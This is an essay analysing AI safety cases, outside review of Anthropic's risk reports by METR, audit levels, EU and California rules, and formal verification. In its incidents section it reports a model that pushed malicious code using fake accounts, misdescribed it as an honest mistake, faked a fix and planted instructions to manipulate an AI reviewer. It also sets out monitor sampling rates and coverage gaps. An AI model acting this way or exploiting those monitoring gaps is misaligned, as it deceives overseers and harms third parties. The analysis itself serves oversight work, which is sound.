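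He also rejects claim 7. The eight routes mostly require a model to do harm on purpose, but the failures at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face incident were largely side effects, including accidental damage to the training process. Anthropic also chose the eight routes itself and prepared for them, so its success with them is weak evidence of how well it would handle a route it had not listed.

In 2024, before its models were this capable, Anthropic sketched what safety cases for such systems might look like. One sketch relied on studying a model's internal workings for signs of planned sabotage, and another relied on showing that training had given the model no incentive to learn sabotage. Both ideas reappear in the August 2026 report as supporting evidence, but the case still starts from what the models can't do.

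### What the incidents showed

Some evidence about known misalignment came from a test of one of the models soon after the period that the report covers. In late July 2026, the AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a set of hacking puzzles, with internet access deliberately allowed and its cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

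XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the most serious run. After failing to solve a puzzle by permitted means, Mythos 5 mistook a real developer's software project for part of the target. It submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press for approval. When a reviewer objected, the model called the problem an honest mistake, pretended to fix it and tried to add the code again. It kept going until it reached its token limit. The developer never accepted the code, and the institute found no real harm from any of the runs.

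The incident fits Anthropic's view that the known misalignment comes from trying too hard to finish a task, rather than from a hidden goal. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed its models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, along with poor operational security. But a model can do a lot of damage without a hidden goal. In simulated workplaces, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues saw models covertly change code, help users commit fraud and mislabel transcripts to influence what happened later.

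Five of the eight other Mythos 5 runs bear directly on claim 5. In them, the model expected an AI to review its code and tried to plant instructions that would steer the reviewer. Anthropic uses Claude to review its internal code changes. A safety case that relies on AI reviewers needs tests in which the model under review tries to manipulate them, though the attempts in these runs are not evidence that AI review would fail.

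Newer models did much less of this in both organisations' follow-up tests. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, while the institute can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. Only Anthropic's explanation would support a trustworthiness argument.

Anthropic also had trouble finding some earlier incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests that found three cases of models gaining access to real systems without permission. In August, staff realised that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity. This wider search is good evidence that overt incidents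 of this kind are rare, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic would stop one in time, since the fourth case went unnoticed for about seven months.

Claim 5 assumes that a model would have to misbehave many times to cause a catastrophe, and that monitoring would catch at least one attempt. Mowshowitz reports that one of the main monitors reads a 25 per cent sample of the potentially risky actions that models take in common coding tools. A second stage cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also threw out most of the real problems. People then read about 50 of the remaining transcripts a week.

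If a monitor samples a quarter of the attempts and recognises 60 per cent of those it sees, it has a 15 per cent chance of catching any given attempt. Over 20 independent attempts, it has about a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one. The estimate fails if all 20 take place somewhere the monitor doesn't look, as happened with the contractors. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in monitoring.

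### METR's verdict

Anthropic's risk ratings have risen as its models have improved. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's summer 2025 models as very low but not fully negligible. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. It added that some errors the company had made were tolerable at that level of capability but reflected a standard of rigour "that would be insufficient for more capable future models". By August, its rating for misalignment risk had risen to low.

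METR (2026) reviewed the case for Claude Opus 4.6 in March and accepted that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it found several weak subclaims and some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. Some of METR's confidence came from the model's record in public use, as with the February argument on automated research. That kind of evidence is riskier to collect for more dangerous models.

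In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August argument on METR's behalf. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than readers would have thought. The review was fairly light. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but removed nothing.

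So in late 2026 the case still relied mainly on the inability argument, although it was meant to go beyond it. This is acceptable while the models are limited, but the August rating gives little reason to think it would be for a successor that is better at hiding its actions. Anthropic would need the other evidence to improve at least as fast as its models. OpenAI draws on similar evidence. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short.

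### How high confidence can go

If Anthropic's eight claims are independent, a reader who is 90 per cent sure of each can be only 43 per cent sure that all eight are true (0.9⁸). Barrett and colleagues applied the same kind of multiplication to the cyber template.

Several of these claims rely on claim 1, so they are not independent. If the eight claims were either all true or all false, the reader could be 90 per cent sure of the whole set. That is the maximum, because the whole set cannot be more likely to be true than its least likely claim.

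Dependence has the opposite effect when several lines of evidence support a single claim. Anthropic supports claim 3 with four: experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately made models misaligned, a review of the training process, and the alignment assessment. Suppose a reader starts with a 20 per cent suspicion of pervasive misalignment, and each line of evidence cuts the odds of it to a third. If the four are independent, the suspicion falls to 0.3 per cent. If all four rely on the assumption that misbehaviour would be visible, together they may be little stronger than one, and the suspicion falls only to about 8 per cent.

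Doubt about an argument is different from the chance of a catastrophe, since an unsound argument may still have a true conclusion. A reader can combine the two:

risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is) + (chance it is unsound × risk if it is)

Suppose the risk is 0.01 per cent if the argument is sound and 5 per cent if it isn't. A reader who is 43 per cent sure of the argument should put the risk at about 2.9 per cent, and one who is 90 per cent sure should put it at about 0.5 per cent. To get below 0.25 per cent, the reader would have to be about 95 per cent sure. If the argument depends on eight independent claims, that means being about 99.4 per cent sure of each. Lowering the argument's own estimate from 0.01 to 0.001 per cent would hardly change these totals, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

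A similar limit applies when risk is rated in words. Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low, and Mowshowitz observes that the total risk therefore can't be very low, regardless of the other claims.

### Should companies have to make a high-assurance case?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, argued in early 2025 that companies are unlikely to reach such confidence for AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. The standard he had in mind was a total existential risk of less than 0.25 per cent over a company's lifetime. If a company builds such a system within four years, he thinks it has less than a 20 per cent chance of producing an adequate safety case.

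One obstacle is preventing theft of the model, which would probably require the highest of RAND's five security levels. That level is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. Greenblatt doubts that any company could reach it in four years without severely hampering its own work.

The other main obstacle is scheming. Even if all the evidence about a model turned out well, which he considers unlikely, he might still see a 3 per cent chance that it was scheming. Lowering that estimate to 0.25 per cent would take a further argument strong enough to cut it about twelvefold. A model may well be safe even if no one can show that it is. Greenblatt says it may be much easier to achieve an 80 per cent chance that a system is safe than to be nearly certain of its safety in 80 per cent of cases.

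Earlier AI systems might help with the research. In Greenblatt's optimistic estimate, a company has one year with systems that triple the pace of research and another with systems that multiply it by ten. If delays and other difficulties take away half of the gain, the company gets about six extra years of work. But about five of those years come from the faster systems, and the company would first need to show that those systems weren't sabotaging the research.

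He also expects companies to go ahead without a safety case, because waiting for one could take many years and rivals would overtake them. He doesn't think a notably more careful company should necessarily wait, since it could use its systems to reduce the danger from the others. Where development will continue anyway, he would rather researchers analyse the risk and look for clear evidence of danger. A test designed for a safety case is of little use if a bad result wouldn't change anyone's plans.

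METR's October verdict strengthens the first part of this argument. The evidence was not enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, even in models considered safe mainly because their abilities were limited. That reason would not apply to a system that surpassed human experts, so the weaker evidence would have to support a much stricter claim.

There may still be good reason to demand a high-assurance case. Greenblatt's estimate assumes a four-year race, and he sets aside the possibility that governments or an agreement between companies could slow everyone down. A requirement that bound all the leading developers would weaken the objection about rivals and allow more time for the security work. It would also shift the burden of proof to developers. Without such a requirement, critics have to show that a system is dangerous, using evidence that the developer mostly controls.

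A failed attempt would be useful too. Anthropic's report was detailed enough for METR to identify which parts of the argument were weak and what was actually keeping the risk low. A company that tried to meet the 0.25 per cent target and reached only 3 per cent would give governments and its own board a number to act on and a list of what it couldn't prove. The attempt would also provide much of the risk analysis that Greenblatt wants, as long as the company reported the gaps as prominently as the successes.

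But if nobody can write a high-assurance case for a given system, requiring one effectively bans that system for now. A ban may be justified when the possible harm is extinction, but those who favour one should defend it openly and address its drawbacks, including the chance that someone not covered by it would build the system anyway. If only one careful company accepted the requirement, Greenblatt's objection would still largely apply. That company could still publish its best estimate of the risk and the strongest reasons to think the estimate is too low.

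## Who checks the case, and what the law requires

Anthropic wrote its own case on misalignment, listed the threats itself and rated the risk "low". Anyone relying on such a case needs to know who checked it as well as what it contains. Older engineering standards, including IEC 61508 and DO-178C, require both more evidence and more independence in checking it as the hazard grows.

### Degrees of independence

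The people who wrote the case are its cheapest reviewers. They know the system best and can look at anything, but they have a stake in the result and will probably repeat their own assumptions.

A separate internal team can disagree with a safety case's authors and can see confidential material without a new contract. Bowman and colleagues published a review by such a team with their 2025 sabotage report. But internal reviewers have the same employer as the authors, and usually the same deadlines.

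An outsider the company invites brings different assumptions and a reputation that doesn't depend on the product. The company spends staff time answering questions and risks having its secrets leak. But it still decides what the outsider sees and whether to invite them back.

A public body with a legal right of access, like a bank examiner, can inspect things the company would rather not show, and the company can't veto what it reports. Setting one up takes legislation, secure systems and staff with rare skills, and the body may be slow.

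Suppose the team that writes a safety case overlooks 20 per cent of its serious flaws. If a reviewer independently overlooks 20 per cent, only 4 per cent of the flaws go unnoticed by both. A colleague trained in the same methods might overlook 80 per cent of the flaws the team missed, and then 16 per cent would go unnoticed.

### METR's terms with Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a detailed example of review by an invited outsider. In most, Anthropic writes the argument and METR criticises it. This is quicker than building a separate case, but it lets the company choose the questions.

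METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the non-public material that the reviewers saw, including the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from alignment tests and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that the model was below a capability threshold. METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

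In one of its answers, Anthropic had first indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Someone with only the public report could hardly have prompted that correction. But METR still had to trust Anthropic on other points, including its estimates of how much effective computing power had grown between models.

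By early 2026 the process was more thorough. For the review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points. It also read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic revised its report in response, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. The changes improved the report, but a reviewer who helps to repair a case is then partly judging its own work. METR dealt with this by publishing its reviews of both versions.

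Anthropic had the right to redact sensitive information from the review, and METR reworded one minor point as a result. Anthropic could also veto publication. METR (2026) explained that the process was still a pilot and that it wanted future terms to allow only redactions.

A veto does less damage if people know that a review is under way, because they will notice if it never appears. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report. The greater danger is that a reviewer softens its verdict to avoid a veto. Suppose a reader is 70 per cent confident that a case is sound, and a frank reviewer would object to 80 per cent of unsound cases and 10 per cent of sound ones. A favourable review then raises the reader's confidence to 91 per cent. If the reviewer turned half of its objections into approvals, a favourable review would raise it only to 79 per cent. There is no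 sign that METR did this. The veto still applied in October 2026, when Jurkovic and colleagues published their very critical review of the misalignment case.

That month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced new terms that gave a METR team "employee-like access." The team's six members received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic gave up its veto and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

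METR's two November publications, on the acceleration of AI research, came from work that began before this announcement. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from them, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. A company with such a broad right to redact can hide almost as much as one with a veto, but METR's right to disclose redactions lets readers know that something is missing.

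Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it isn't, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Money is less of a concern, since Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work and METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

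Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges is right that the evaluators have less authority, since Anthropic can dismiss them and a bank can't dismiss its examiners. But Gyges goes too far in rejecting the comparison outright, because METR has made Anthropic correct a report and has publicly disputed the company's conclusions.

Deep access also makes the reviewer a target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models, and that in May others tried to reach internal data through a part of its systems that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. The risk grows with each company that shares its secrets with the same evaluator, because one break-in could expose them all. METR has already run a pilot assessment of four companies, described in its *Frontier Risk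 Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for outside audits. At each higher level, the auditor has more time and deeper access, and relies less on the company's own claims.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
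| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of the model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safety policy | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months; some access to the model's internals; decision records; interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
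| 3. High | Years; full access to every model, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Collusion between several parties; tampering with the monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

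Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. METR's November study involved eleven weeks of work, interviews and internal data, and its access came close to level 2. The October review of the misalignment case relied on a single document, so it fell short of even level 1, in which the auditor tests the model.

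The levels measure the auditor's confidence, so an auditor could conclude at level 3 that a company's safeguards are terrible. Unlike integrity levels, they don't start from a hazard. Brundage and colleagues describe the evidence but mostly leave open which hazards require it, saying only that a higher level suits risks that people worry about more, or companies with strong incentives to cut corners.

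Two of their rules would fit any scheme. Each audit should state the conditions on which its conclusions depend, and the conclusions should lapse when those conditions change. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do. MIL-STD-882E similarly treats missing evidence as risk.

### The European code

Under the EU's AI Act, computing power largely determines which developers have the heaviest duties. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can contest that presumption, and the European Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

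The Code then scales the duties mainly by capability. A developer must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and add a safety margin to allow for poor elicitation, improvement after the assessment, and safeguards that work less well than expected. This is close to the inequality for staying below a threshold, although each developer decides the size of its margin. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test the model, unless the developer searches properly and can't find qualified ones.

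Developers have lighter duties, and don't need outside evaluators, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which will normally have had a full assessment. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also foresee no materially different route to harm, and know of no difference in the model's design, affordances or safeguards that would raise the risk.

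This is a sensible way to avoid repeating a full assessment for a small, cheap version of a model that the developer has already assessed. Comparing each model with one that had a full assessment also prevents many small gains in capability from adding up unnoticed. But the comparison depends on the quality of the benchmarks, and if they are saturated, a much more capable model could still appear to qualify.

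### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters (the numbers set in training) times the number of tokens in the training text. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × 10²⁵, above the European threshold but below the Californian one. A model with 30 billion parameters trained on the same text would need 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations and fall below both, even if better methods had made it just as capable. Legislators like computing power as a measure because anyone with the records can calculate it before testing begins. But as training methods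 improve, increasingly dangerous models will fall below any fixed threshold. The revenue test spares small companies the cost of compliance, no matter how dangerous their models are.

Each large developer has to publish a framework that explains how it:

- sets thresholds for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, and tests whether a model has reached them
- reduces the risk and decides whether its safeguards are adequate
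- uses outside assessors
- protects unreleased models from theft
- responds to serious incidents
- manages the risk from models it uses internally.

SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how much outsiders took part.

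The developer chooses the thresholds, the tests and how sure it needs to be, and it doesn't have to commission an outside review. But it does have to follow its own framework, and a violation can cost it up to $1 million. This gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since violations of a precise promise are easier to prove.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, defends the law's general approach. Governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early or leave people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence, which lawmakers can use to write better rules later. Public bodies are meant to verify what the companies disclose. California still has to settle which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should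 be and how officials should sort information about incidents. The required level of detail is especially important, because officials can't check whether a company has kept a promise if the promise is too vague. The report also says that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, without which the state would mostly have to take the companies' disclosures on trust.

### One company's translation

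OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both the Code and SB 53. It covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, whereas the company's Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But the new framework did not lower the capability thresholds to match. Its top tier for cyberattacks repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word, and its middle tier for biological weapons closely follows the definition of High. A model might help someone kill 50 people well before it reached either tier.

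The law did lead OpenAI to address manipulation again. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, but the Code lists harmful manipulation among its systemic risks. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets out no tiers for it.

The document gives no figure for the safety margin. As an example, it cites OpenAI's practice of treating a model as over a threshold when the company can't rule that out. It says that OpenAI "may" consult outside experts. At its six-monthly checks, OpenAI considers it unnecessary to update a model's report if the company plans to release a more capable model within a month. That avoids wasted work, but if the launch slips, people will keep using the old model with an out-of-date report.

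### Bills in Congress

Three proposals in the US Congress would give the government more power than SB 53 does. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026, and none would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator's power to block a model would depend mostly on what the evaluations found. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures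 would not start for 18 months.

The bills therefore differ in what would prompt the government to act. A rule triggered by release would not have applied to the OpenAI model that reached outside systems in July 2026, because the company was still testing it. Evaluators inside the company might have heard the two employees' warnings about security. These evaluators would also be the first reviewers of frontier AI in the United States whom a company could not dismiss. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), from a House of Commons committee, also addresses safety evidence before release.

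### The case against mandatory tiers

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. A law that specified tests now could soon be out of date. If a legislature had chosen apprentice-level hacking puzzles as its test in early 2024, they would have been nearly useless for comparing the leading models two years later.

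This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law. It is a much weaker argument against requiring developers to make a case, let outsiders see the evidence and publish the result, because those requirements don't depend on the method. They would also help the science mature. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while judgements about risk stay opaque. Anthropic replies that some of the evidence would help malicious people or competitors. Both concerns are reasonable. Giving outside reviewers regular access is a compromise, although everyone else would have to rely on the reviewers' judgement.

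Mandatory audits could also become a formality. Companies may shop for lenient auditors, and an auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose using standard contracts and letting auditors choose their own measures. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such an organisation could also test auditors by giving several of them the same safety case with ten planted flaws and publishing how many each one found.

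The shortage of reviewers is harder to fix. If five companies each released four models a year that needed a level 2 audit, the audits would cost $20 million at $1 million each. That is affordable, since METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. But if each audit took six specialists three months, the work would need 30 of them full time, and many people with the right skills own shares in the companies. Accountants often see a threat to a firm's independence when one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. An auditor with five equal clients would get 20 per cent from each. Brundage and colleagues therefore want to find ways to pay auditors without making them financially dependent on the companies they audit.

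The shortage of qualified reviewers is a reason to have tiers, as long as the tiers are good. If every new model needed a full outside review, the few qualified people would spend much of their time on models that could do little harm.

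## When a strong guarantee is wasted effort

Unnecessary evidence wastes money as well as reviewers' time. A simple rule helps to show when extra evidence is worth buying:

p × s × L > cost of the evidence + expected cost of false alarms

Here p is the chance that the system would cause the harm if the developer went ahead without the extra evidence, s is the chance that the evidence would reveal the problem in time to prevent the harm, and L is the loss if the harm occurs. The left side is the loss the developer can expect to avoid.

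In two invented cases, a developer considers a $2 million study that has an even chance of revealing a problem.

| | Case 1: delivery scheduler | Case 2: autonomous hacking agent |
|---|---|---|
| p | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| s | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| L | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected benefit | $500 | $500 million |
| Cost of the study | $2 million | $2 million |

The study would waste almost all of its cost on the scheduler, but for the hacking agent it would return $250 for every dollar.

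Suppose the study also finds a problem in 5 per cent of safe systems, and each false alarm delays a product at a cost of $40 million. That adds about $2 million to the right side. This barely affects the decision to buy the study for the hacking agent, which would be worthwhile even if a false alarm cost $10 billion.

More studies of the hacking agent eventually become wasteful too. A second, equally good and independent study would catch half of what the first missed, so it would be worth $250 million, and a third would be worth $125 million. Each study costs about $4 million, including the cost of false alarms, so the developer should buy the seventh, worth $7.8 million, but not the eighth, worth $3.9 million. If the studies miss the same problems, the developer should stop sooner.

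### Small hazards, fixed decisions and cheaper fixes

If the hazard is negligible, an expensive study isn't worth buying, however good its evidence. For the scheduler, even a study certain to find any problem would be worth only $1,000. The European code saves developers from this waste by giving them lighter duties for models similar to one already assessed. But a developer needs some reason to think that p is one in a million, so it should run a cheap screening test before deciding to skip the expensive one.

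Evidence is also wasted when no result would change the decision. If a company will launch on Monday regardless, and the results arrive on Wednesday, s is zero however dangerous the product is. The waste is less obvious when a developer already applies its strictest safeguards because it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. A laboratory trial to settle the question is useful only if a bad result would lead to something stricter, or a good one would let the developer relax the safeguards. (The rule leaves out the savings from relaxing them, which belong on the left side.) Before ordering a study, a developer can write down what it would do after each possible result. If it would do the same thing in every case, and nobody else would act on the results, it should skip the study.

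A study can pass the rule and still be a poor use of money. Suppose an agent that pays invoices has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 billion loss. A $2 million study with s at one half would save an expected $5 million. But a spending limit that costs $100,000 and prevents 80 per cent of such losses would save an expected $8 million. Once the limit is in place, p falls to 0.2 per cent and the study is worth only $1 million, half its cost. The developer should apply the cheaper measure first, then redo the calculation. It should also count running costs, which can be large for measures such as OpenAI's monitoring.

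### Certificates for security products

A guarantee can also be rigorous but cover the wrong thing. This has long been a problem with the Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls. The vendor writes a security target, which describes what the product is supposed to protect and how. An independent laboratory then checks the product against that target at one of seven evaluation assurance levels.

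| Level | Main evidence it adds | Attackers the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent tests and a search for publicly known weaknesses, without the developer's help | No level set |
| 2 | The developer's design information and test results, some of which the laboratory confirms | Basic |
| 3 | Fuller tests, and controls against tampering during development | Basic |
| 4 | A more detailed design, and the code of the security functions | Slightly above basic |
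| 5 | Design documents in a notation with strict rules, and a well-structured product | Moderate |
| 6 | A mathematical model of some security policies, and a simple, layered design | High |
| 7 | A formally verified design, and more independent testing | High |

Level 4 is the highest that a vendor could probably afford to apply to an existing product, and level 6 is for cases where the value of what the product protects "justifies the additional costs". In the decision rule's terms, the standard compares L with the cost of the evidence, and gives less weight to whether the evidence would reveal the problems that matter to the buyer.

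From July 2002, US policy generally required commercial security products for national security systems to pass an approved evaluation. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by Congress's auditors, found that nobody had measured or documented how effective the evaluation scheme was. Fifteen of 18 agencies said they had benefited from it. Eleven of these said having evaluated products available helped them decide what to buy, and nine said they got thorough and accurate documentation. These benefits don't show that evaluated products were harder to break into. The process also took too long, according to FCW's *GAO* (2006), a trade-press account of the audit.

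A product's place on the approved list meant only that it had met its vendor's own security claims. GAO noted that some vendors raised their costs by having features evaluated that agencies might not need. According to *EAL Certification is Dead*, an article by the security vendor Forum Systems, others had the laboratory examine a small part of the product, then advertised a high level of assurance without mentioning how little it covered. For instance, a vendor could have only a firewall's login system evaluated at level 4, then sell the whole firewall as a level 4 product.

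The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the US scheme, began to abandon the levels in October 2009, according to Forum Systems. It stopped accepting evaluations based on them in 2013, according to Black Box's *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing*. According to a statement of the reasons quoted in Owl Cyber Defense's *common criteria evaluation assurance level and data diodes*, level 4 had become the usual standard although its generic requirements were not "relevant, achievable and repeatable in all cases", which resulted in a "false label of assurance".

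NIAP replaced the levels with protection profiles, each of which sets security requirements and tests for one type of product. Government agencies, vendors, academics and laboratories write the profiles together and keep them up to date (NIAP, 2023). A vendor therefore has much less freedom to choose an easy target.

AI developers could use the same approach. A profile for agents that read email might require tests with malicious instructions hidden in messages, while a profile for downloadable models might require the developer to retrain the model as an attacker would. The four audit levels that Brundage and colleagues propose could mislead people too, if companies advertise a level without saying which hazards the auditor examined. But whoever writes a profile has to know which tests matter, and perhaps nobody knows that for a new kind of model.

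### What a proof covers

Formal verification is the strongest evidence for software. Engineers write a precise specification and prove mathematically that the program meets it for every possible input, which testing can almost never show. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, whose proof took about 20 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that the whole project, including the design, took about 25 person-years and that it could repeat the work in less than ten.

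The seL4 project reports that the verified code has had no functional correctness defects since the group completed the proof in 2009. A kernel is a good target for so much effort because it is small and everything else on the computer depends on it. According to Trustworthy Systems, conventional certification at level 6 of the Common Criteria would have cost about $8.7 million by an industry rule of thumb and given less assurance. (Other versions of that rule are ten times as high.)

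A proof depends on assumptions. *What the Proofs Assume* lists those behind the proofs of the seL4 kernel, including that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of low-level code are correct, and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code have loaded the kernel correctly. The proof that secrets don't leak doesn't cover leaks through the timing of operations. The project advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about the assumptions instead. Once the proof is complete, another year spent double-checking it would probably be wasted, while a year spent checking the start-up code might reveal a fault.

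For a language model, the difficulty starts with the specification. Engineers could prove that the code running the model, which is ordinary software, does every multiplication correctly. But the same theorem would hold for a model that refuses to help a poisoner and for one that gives detailed instructions, because the two models differ only in the numbers set by training. A useful proof would need an exact definition of a harmful answer, and nobody has a formula that picks out every text that would help a poisoner and no others. *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) makes the same basic point about a popular language for specifying software designs, which is that someone has to define a property before anyone can verify it.

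Proofs are more useful for the software around a model. Engineers could prove, for instance, that a payment system enforces a daily spending limit whatever requests it receives. The seL4 proof works this way, since it holds whatever the programs running on the kernel do. Such proofs can support a control argument by showing that a model can't break certain limits by itself, but they can't rule out the model persuading an employee to raise those limits.

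### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes extending guarantees from software to an AI system's effects on the world. It requires three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system's surroundings behave and respond to it
- a safety specification, which states what must not happen
- a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

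For an AI that controls the pumps in a waterworks, the world model would be equations for flow and pressure, and the specification might be that no pipe exceeds its rated pressure. The verifier would prove that the AI never issues a sequence of commands that breaks this limit, or put an upper bound on the chance that it does.

The main objection is that nobody can write the world model or the specification for general-purpose AI. A proof that a chatbot will never help start a pandemic would need a model of biology, laboratories and the people who read the chatbot's answers. The proposal partly addresses this by requiring only a world model detailed enough for the specification and the intended use, and by recommending that the model overestimate possible effects where feasible. Overestimating works well for the waterworks, where an engineer can assume that every valve sticks at the worst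 moment. But almost any biology lesson from the chatbot would count as dangerous under equally cautious assumptions, so the verifier would reject every useful chatbot.

The guarantee is also no better than the world model. As with any safety case, once the calculated risk is tiny, most of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Money would then be better spent checking the world model than tightening the proof. Guaranteed safe AI is therefore promising for narrow systems in well-understood settings. For a general-purpose model, a proof would at present be either impossible or too narrow to matter much.

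### When proofs become cheap

Formal verification used to be too expensive for most software. A Trustworthy Systems document puts the cost of formally verified, high-assurance systems at around $200 to $400 per line of critical code. At that rate, a million lines would cost $200 million to $400 million.

AI has changed this quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude also found and fixed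 hundreds of bugs.

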